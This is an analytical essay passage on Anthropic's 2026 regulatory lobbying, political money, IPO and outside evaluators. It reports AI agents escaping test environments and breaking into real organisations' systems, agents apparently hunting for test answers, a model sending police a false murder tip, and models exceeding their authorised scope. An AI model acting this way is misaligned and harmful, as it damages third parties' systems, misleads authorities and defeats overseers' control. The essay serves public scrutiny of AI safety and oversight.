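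Anthropic doesn't always favour the mildest version of a safety bill. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic and the advocacy group Encode supported the AI safety language in a Massachusetts bill, while OpenAI objected and asked lawmakers to consider a requirement like the one in Illinois. A company that wanted only weak rules would have had good reason to join OpenAI's objection.

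### The leaked federal bill

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed national rules in its Advanced AI Framework. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), its central demand is mandatory testing for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control and automated AI research. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the rules would cover only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Axios expected critics to say that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance.

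On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The angriest critics were those who wanted stronger rules. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in July.

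| | Anthropic's draft compared with the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Weaker: evaluators certify themselves, and the government sets no standards for them |
| New rules as AI changes | Weaker: the Commerce Department gets almost no power to write them |
| Stopping a dangerous model | Weaker: Commerce must persuade a federal court |
| State laws on frontier AI | Overrides them, as FRONTIER mostly would, and also stops states from suspending models |
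| Evaluators' access to information | Better |
| Company security, escaped models and automated AI research | Better |

The AI companies would choose and pay their evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would therefore compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Car makers, by contrast, can't choose who runs the crash tests that rate their cars.

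Under the draft, the government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm that stopping the model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft didn't mention the harm of letting the model run.

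If Anthropic had to stop all sales for a month, it would lose about $5.7 billion in revenue at its third-quarter rate, more than five times the draft's damage threshold for a catastrophe. An order against one model would cost less because customers could use an older one. But the most successful models would be the most expensive to stop, and they may also be the most dangerous.

### Anthropic's replies

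Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the critics within days. Mowshowitz reproduces and disputes his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

Cimino said that federal law should override state laws only narrowly and in exchange for a strong national standard. The draft would replace state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including most of SB 53 and SB 315, but leave state laws on child safety and civil rights in place. In its June framework, Anthropic had said that Congress shouldn't override state laws unless the federal regime was at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, replied that the draft was weaker than the framework and so did not meet Anthropic's own condition.

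Bores's objection, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, seems right. Cimino conceded part of it by promising to rewrite the section to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators.

Calvin went further, saying that the draft would probably make it harder for a court to block a frontier model. Eight states suing OpenAI have asked for a court order barring further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist, and the draft's ban on states suspending models might prevent such an order.

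Cimino defended the high bar for stopping a model because the government could abuse such a strong power. Anthropic had good reason to fear this after the Pentagon's ban and the 18-day suspension of Fable 5. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable," credited Anthropic with proposing more than its rivals had, and also thought a company might sensibly limit powers that a hostile president could misuse. But a law can guard against abuse without such a high bar, for example by letting the government stop a model first and the company challenge the order quickly in court, as Mowshowitz proposes.

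It is also unclear how much the bill would protect Anthropic. Cimino said it wouldn't replace export controls, which the government had used against Fable 5. However, CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft bars every agency except Commerce from suspending a model and requires Commerce to go to court. If Cimino is right, the government could repeat the Fable order, and the bill would serve Anthropic's interests less than its critics suppose.

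His third reply was that the thresholds came directly from California law. The numbers do match, but SB 53 uses them to define the risks that developers must plan for and report on, and it gives the state no power to block a model. In Anthropic's draft, they determine when the government may act at all, and thresholds that are reasonable for planning and reporting can be too high for emergency intervention.

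Cimino also pointed to improvements since June. A court could stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, and developers would have to report a model that escaped and got into outside systems. Mowshowitz accepts that the court's power over internal use is a big improvement, but still thinks the draft is weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act.

The draft fits the protective kind of capture much better than the kind Sacks described. Start-ups are exempt, and OpenAI and xAI would get the same protection from the government as Anthropic. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is more afraid that the government will enforce rules against Anthropic than that it will fail to enforce them against everyone. But Anthropic was cautious about early intervention before it had any public quarrel with the White House. In 2024, it asked California lawmakers to amend the bill Newsom later vetoed so that the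 state would have less power to act before harm occurred.

In his reply to Calvin, which thezvi reproduces, Amodei admitted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better. He also said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed, when supporting AI regulation was politically dangerous. That support did carry a political risk, as Sacks's attack showed, but the risk doesn't make the later draft any stronger.

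### Political money

AI companies and their leaders have also paid for political campaigns on both sides of the argument.

| Group | Position | Main funders | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against most state AI rules | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others | More than $100 million in commitments at its launch in August 2025 |
| Meta's political committees | Against strict state AI rules | Meta | $65 million, of which Meta later withdrew $25 million |
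| Public First Action | For AI safety rules | Anthropic | At least $20 million from Anthropic |
| AnthroPAC | Gives to both parties | Anthropic employees | Up to $5,000 from each employee |

The sums for Anthropic's side come from the news aggregator AllMind, which also mentions a report that the AI industry was putting $185 million into the 2026 midterm elections. Anthropic said it donated because AI policy decisions in the next few years would affect nearly every part of public life.

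Anthropic's $20 million donation equals about four hours of its 2026 revenue, so it is weak evidence of sacrifice. Its opponents had at least $140 million, seven times as much, from Leading the Future's initial commitments and what remained of Meta's spending. Anthropic may have influenced state laws through its expertise and reputation, but not by outspending its opponents.

Brockman's donations were personal, and OpenAI did not fund Leading the Future. Still, a company's public support for regulation is harder to believe when its president finances a campaign against state rules.

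### The warning to investors

Anthropic told investors in its October 2026 prospectus that its positions on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists possible forms, including investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and visa problems for its staff. Anthropic said it still expected to fund political groups and speak out.

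Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that government agencies provide less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, so losing their contracts wouldn't by itself hurt the company much. But the government can also frighten away commercial customers or take a product off the market, as it did with Fable 5. A company that cared only about the next year's profit would probably have kept quiet about regulation, as several of Anthropic's competitors did.

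This counts against the simplest version of Sacks's charge but doesn't refute it, since prospectuses list even remote risks. Lobbying is only one source of Anthropic's trouble with the administration, and the supply-chain designation followed a contract dispute. The clearest evidence linking lobbying to political anger is Albergotti's 2025 report that the campaign against the ban on state laws had annoyed White House staff. A company might also accept years of political trouble if it expected to profit from the rules later, or if its stand helped it recruit.

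### Whether rivals moved towards regulation

OpenAI's position has changed considerably since it said it could accept SB 53. In June 2026 it published its own proposal for governing frontier AI, and on 9 September Reuters reported that it was pushing for mandatory national safety rules.

Anthropic may have made support for regulation more respectable in the industry, but it is unclear whether its example led OpenAI to support regulation. OpenAI's June proposal came eight days before Anthropic's framework, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). By September OpenAI also had its own reasons, as it was under pressure after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July and a senator opened an investigation.

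A national law can relieve companies of 50 different sets of rules, which is a legitimate aim, but it can also leave the public with less protection. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's June proposal gave far more detail on overriding state laws than on the tests, thresholds and evaluators that would replace them. Anthropic's draft has a milder version of the same fault. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but says it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its effect on state laws.

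On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

The accord reached further than Anthropic's example had alone, because it brought in Meta and xAI, which rank near the bottom of the AI Safety Index. Signing committed them to little, since each company could decide how much its promises required. A signatory that dismissed its auditor would break its promise to the president, but it would break the law only if a state such as Illinois required the audit. Anthropic's draft bill would replace that state requirement with evaluators who certify themselves.

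## The agent break-ins of 2026 and the pledges that followed

The White House accord followed a summer in which AI agents being tested by their developers broke into other organisations' computers. Customers could not have noticed these failures, so the episode tests what happens to a reputation for safety when hidden problems become public. OpenAI's spokesman said "every major AI lab" had identified the same problem, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI and Anthropic are the easiest to compare because both disclosed break-ins in the second half of July.

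### Who disclosed what, and when

In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the intrusion lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face's investigators think the agents were looking for the answers to their test.

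Anthropic's tests were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, its testing partner, so Claude did not have to break out. But Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. While looking for the secret information it had been instructed to find, it broke into three real organisations.

| Incident | First public disclosure | Time since the incident | Did the developer disclose it first? |
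|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, 9–13 July | 16 July | Three days | No, Hugging Face did |
| Claude enters three organisations' systems, from April | 30 July | At least three months for the earliest | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5 takes unauthorised actions online during a British government test | 4 August | Unclear | No, the AI Security Institute did |
| Claude sends the police a false tip about a murder, 18 July | 9 October | Nearly 12 weeks | The police and Anthropic both did that day |
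| An OpenAI agent escapes from a training run and contacts an outside chatbot, 20 September | By 25 September | Five days at most | Yes |

Anthropic started looking for break-ins only after OpenAI had disclosed its own, according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Discloses Hacking Incidents Amid Alarm Over OpenAI Autonomous Cyberattacks*. It reviewed 141,006 test runs, and TechSpot reports that it found the three incidents in six of them. Anthropic announced the incidents itself before the press reported them. OpenAI's disclosure had led a competitor to check its records and publish the result, which is roughly what a race to the top should produce. But Anthropic, the company best known for safety, had also overlooked a break-in in its own records since April.

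The false tip came to light more slowly. Anthropic discovered it in late September and told the Philadelphia police in the week of 9 October. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* quotes the police calling the delay "unacceptable". At the same time, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had misused some government websites. The Trump administration responded by requiring all AI companies to notify the people affected by such incidents.

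OpenAI may have kept more from the public. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that it had made 27 incidents public by mid-November but had told investigators about more than 80. No court has tested the claim, and the larger figure is for losses of control, most of which may have harmed nobody.

### Anthropic's letter to Congress

In August, 22 House Democrats asked Anthropic to explain the three break-ins. The company replied on 24 August that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Nathan Calvin of Encode quoted this explanation in a list of complaints that thezvi reproduces, and said Anthropic later walked it back.

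The difference between the two explanations matters commercially. Any company can fix a misconfigured test with better procedures, but customers can't check whether a model will keep attacking despite signs that its targets are real. Anthropic has built its reputation on preventing that kind of fault.

Anthropic also reached its conclusion too quickly. A week after the letter, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described an in-depth analysis of the incidents as still under way. The company reported its findings in September, and noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* summarises the new explanation as biased reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic conceded that its models were not "perfectly aligned".

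The staff who wrote the letter gave Congress the explanation that suited Anthropic before the people studying the transcripts had finished. They may have believed that first explanation, so the letter was not necessarily dishonest. Representative Greg Casar complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic had also not said whether it would keep pursuing self-improving AI before it had guardrails to prevent a repeat.

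To its credit, Anthropic published the correction, although some critics had already called the first explanation implausible. It also signed an agreement with METR for an eight-week independent investigation. The agreement gave METR access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees, who could share confidential information.

### Which company paid more

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
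|---|---|---|
| House Democrats who signed letters in August | 29 | 22 |
| California's attorney general | Investigated it and sued on 16 November | Investigated it, but did not include it in that lawsuit |
| Lawsuit by four advocacy groups, 12 November | Defendant | Defendant |
| Training | Two-week partial pause in August, much wider pause in September | Paused its riskier training environments for several weeks |
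| Products | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Delayed its next model, though Amodei said no incident had prompted this |

Bonta said in September that his office was examining both companies, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. OpenAI complained that the lawsuit singled it out. Bonta is seeking small fines of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, OpenAI would owe $400,000. The court order he wants could cost OpenAI far more by changing how it tests its models.

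OpenAI's own decisions have probably cost it more than any penalty so far. CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing* reports that Altman said in late July that the company had paused testing while it better isolated its test environments. After the September escape, OpenAI stopped most other training of its most capable models and most of those models' work with software tools. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests.

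So OpenAI, which had the weaker reputation for safety, gave up a nearly finished product, and its own accidents explain that decision better than any wish to keep up with Anthropic. It did try to get credit for its caution. When the Associated Press asked what the two companies stood to gain from their warnings about AI, OpenAI's spokeswoman pointed to the training pause (*Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety*, 2026).

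The authorities were harder on OpenAI than on Anthropic, but this doesn't show that Anthropic's safety brand protected it. OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environment, and OpenAI seems to have had more incidents. The authorities might have been just as lenient with an unknown company that had Anthropic's record.

Customers and investors don't seem to have punished Anthropic much either. Its revenue kept growing quickly in the quarter when it disclosed the first break-ins. Growth was slower than before, but other causes are more likely to explain that. OpenAI's revenue is harder to compare because the company was still private.

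Both companies lost employees who were worried about safety. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic a few weeks earlier, thought neither company was acting responsibly. According to Fortune (2026), he thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the risks well and were "locked in a race to get there first".

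### The promise to let evaluators in

On 12 September, days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that AI companies admit embedded evaluators, coordinate on the pace of development and support cooperation between governments. Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a company with access to its models and report on the models' risks. Anthropic committed to admitting them whatever its rivals did. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would also admit evaluators and give them "employee-like access".

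This is better evidence of Anthropic's influence than the spread of scaling policies, because Altman was openly responding to Amodei and the White House accord was more than two weeks away. OpenAI had its own reasons too, and it had already let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack. That investigation also showed that outsiders' access could be much better. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three researchers had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than their own.

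Anthropic's first named evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, was an awkward choice. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic and that Anthropic would pay it for the work. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody who has other significant business with an AI company should evaluate that company.

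Anthropic announced a much stronger arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Reuters had reported days earlier that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, but a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. OpenAI announced its own agreements a month later.

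| Evaluator | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Anthropic can't veto findings; it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | A review of one chapter of a risk report | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models and records and approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
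| METR at OpenAI | One very large training run | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models and OpenAI's alignment tests | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability work on models during training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's programme gives assessors much less access than an employee has. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, adds that none of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows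 its own safety commitments.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Those are fair points about a voluntary pilot programme. But in October OpenAI had fired three safety employees, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired because of how they had communicated with evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whichever account is right, the firings give employees a reason to be careful about what they tell assessors.

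Embedded evaluators matter to the race to the top because they can give companies a reason to do hidden safety work. In the earlier calculation, with a 2% chance of exposure, a company had to earn five times as much from its good name as it could save by skimping. If evaluators raised the chance to 10%, it would need to earn only as much as it could save. But evaluators raise the chance only for work they can examine. A company that agrees the scope in advance knows which work they won't examine, so METR's broad access at Anthropic should give a stronger incentive than four narrow assessments at OpenAI.

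Google, Meta and xAI promised an outside auditor in the White House accord, but the accord does not require the auditor to work inside the company with an employee's access. Reports on the two programmes mention no similar arrangement at any of the three. So by December, OpenAI seems to have been the only one of these rivals to follow Anthropic, and it had done so only in part.

Anthropic's openness also had a drawback. METR's October assessment, even with Anthropic's redactions, gave protesters evidence that AI was already speeding up the company's research. Rivals deciding how much access to give outside evaluators will have noticed this.

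### Calvin's charges and Amodei's reply

In his list of nine complaints, which started with the leaked draft bill, Calvin was in effect questioning what kind of company Anthropic was. Four of the complaints concern speed: Anthropic's in-house chip team, its $500 billion in computing deals, the 26% of its AI research that Claude now leads, and the computing power it uses to accelerate that research. Two concern the rewritten scaling policy and the weaker compliance framework. The other three concern the letter to Congress, the draft bill and a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place".

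Amodei replied publicly in October. He said the conduct behind the charges about speed was ordinary business that predated his call for pacing, and he defended the two policies as necessary for flexibility. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the comment and the bill better.

He mainly argued that Anthropic's costly decisions over the past year far outweighed Calvin's list. Besides the Pentagon dispute, the delay of Mythos and the biology filters, he named support for limits on chip exports, a refusal to sell to Chinese companies and a recent contribution of 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. If that means 5% of the whole company, it was worth about $75 billion when Anthropic went public, far more than the other items are likely to have cost. The contribution is good evidence that the founders will give up money, but weaker evidence of whether they would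 give up their position at the frontier, which was Calvin's question.

Comparing lists can't settle that question, because a company could give up revenue every month and still make the world less safe by speeding up the technology. Amodei answered that the race to the top is "hugely more effective" when the company practising it is at the frontier, so the chips and computing deals are part of the strategy.

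### The MisAnthropic Statement and the stock market debut

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its MisAnthropic Statement on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement reads, "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) counted at least 80 prominent signatories that day, and the total later passed 1,000. The signatories accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that it had warned could escape human control, undercutting its safety pledges, and lobbying for rules that served its own interests.

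The signatories disagree about much else. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) lists the economics Nobel laureate Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl alongside Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance faster, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI. Exame also notes that the statement criticises the company's conduct and isn't a technical test of its models. The statement doesn't claim that Anthropic's rivals are safer.

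Anthropic can reasonably complain that critics hold it to a stricter standard because it promised more. If they do, other companies may decide to promise less. But a reputation keeps a company honest only if people withdraw it when the company falls short, as the signatories were trying to do. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, argued that a company can't convincingly call itself safe while weakening its earlier commitments.

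A more worrying problem is that the researchers who could withdraw that reputation may be reluctant to do so. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* says that Anthropic's leaders built most of the AI safety field and are "roughly its sole funder", and that researchers hold back criticism for fear of losing grants or jobs. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, so their influence could grow. The funding claim is probably exaggerated, and plenty of researchers signed the statement anyway. Still, the experts best able to judge hidden safety work are also the most likely to want Anthropic's money.

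Investors still bought $81.3 billion of Anthropic's shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*. More than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside the company's San Francisco headquarters on 19 November to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful AI systems with little or no human involvement. Coxon said it "literally doesn't matter" whether people invested, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*. He wanted Anthropic to lobby governments and work with its competitors to get the ban.

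No evidence links the protest to the later fall in Anthropic's market value. Steven Adler told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". These researchers were once among Anthropic's closest allies, but their approval mattered more when the company needed recruits than it did just after it raised $81 billion.

### Whether a race to the top requires racing

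The critics' best argument is that a company has to stay at the frontier for its example to count, and staying there pushes everyone else to go faster, which leaves less time for safety work. This argument applies even if Anthropic is sincere.

Suppose Anthropic's presence shortens the time until dangerous AI arrives by a fraction s and raises the industry's yearly safety work by a fraction g. The total amount of safety work done before that point is then (1 + g)(1 − s) times what it would otherwise have been, so it increases only if

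g > s/(1 − s)

If dangerous AI arrives in six years instead of eight, a quarter of the time is lost (s = 25%), and yearly safety work has to rise by a third to make up for it. If dangerous AI arrives in four years, the yearly work has to double.

Anthropic's defenders would say that it barely brings the date forward, because OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers would be racing anyway. If Anthropic shortens the time from 6.2 years to 6, yearly safety work has to rise by only about 3% to reach the same total. They could also say that research on more capable models is more valuable, as Anthropic has argued since 2023. But governments need time to pass laws, and the total doesn't show how much of the extra work addresses problems like hidden aims.

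Nobody has measured s, but it is hard to believe that Anthropic has a large influence on its rivals' safety practices and almost none on their speed. A company that watches Claude closely enough to copy its classifiers can copy its coding agents too. The Center for AI Safety argues that Anthropic, by concentrating on coding, has done more than any other company to advance recursive self-improvement. Anthropic also told investors that its faster development was "strengthening our leadership position", which suggests that its speed does affect competitors.

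Rivals may still respond more to Anthropic's safety practices than to its speed, because before Anthropic existed they already had plenty of reasons to go fast and fewer to be careful. This is the most persuasive defence of the strategy. It is also a reason to welcome an agreement to slow down, which would let Anthropic keep its place without racing for it. In July, Amodei signed a letter with more than 1,000 AI company employees saying that the world may need the option to buy time. Altman didn't sign, though he said OpenAI agreed with many of the letter's principles. By late September, OpenAI's representatives were telling reporters that they had talked to Anthropic and Google about pausing development. Anthropic postponed its next training run in November without making this conditional on any rival doing the same.
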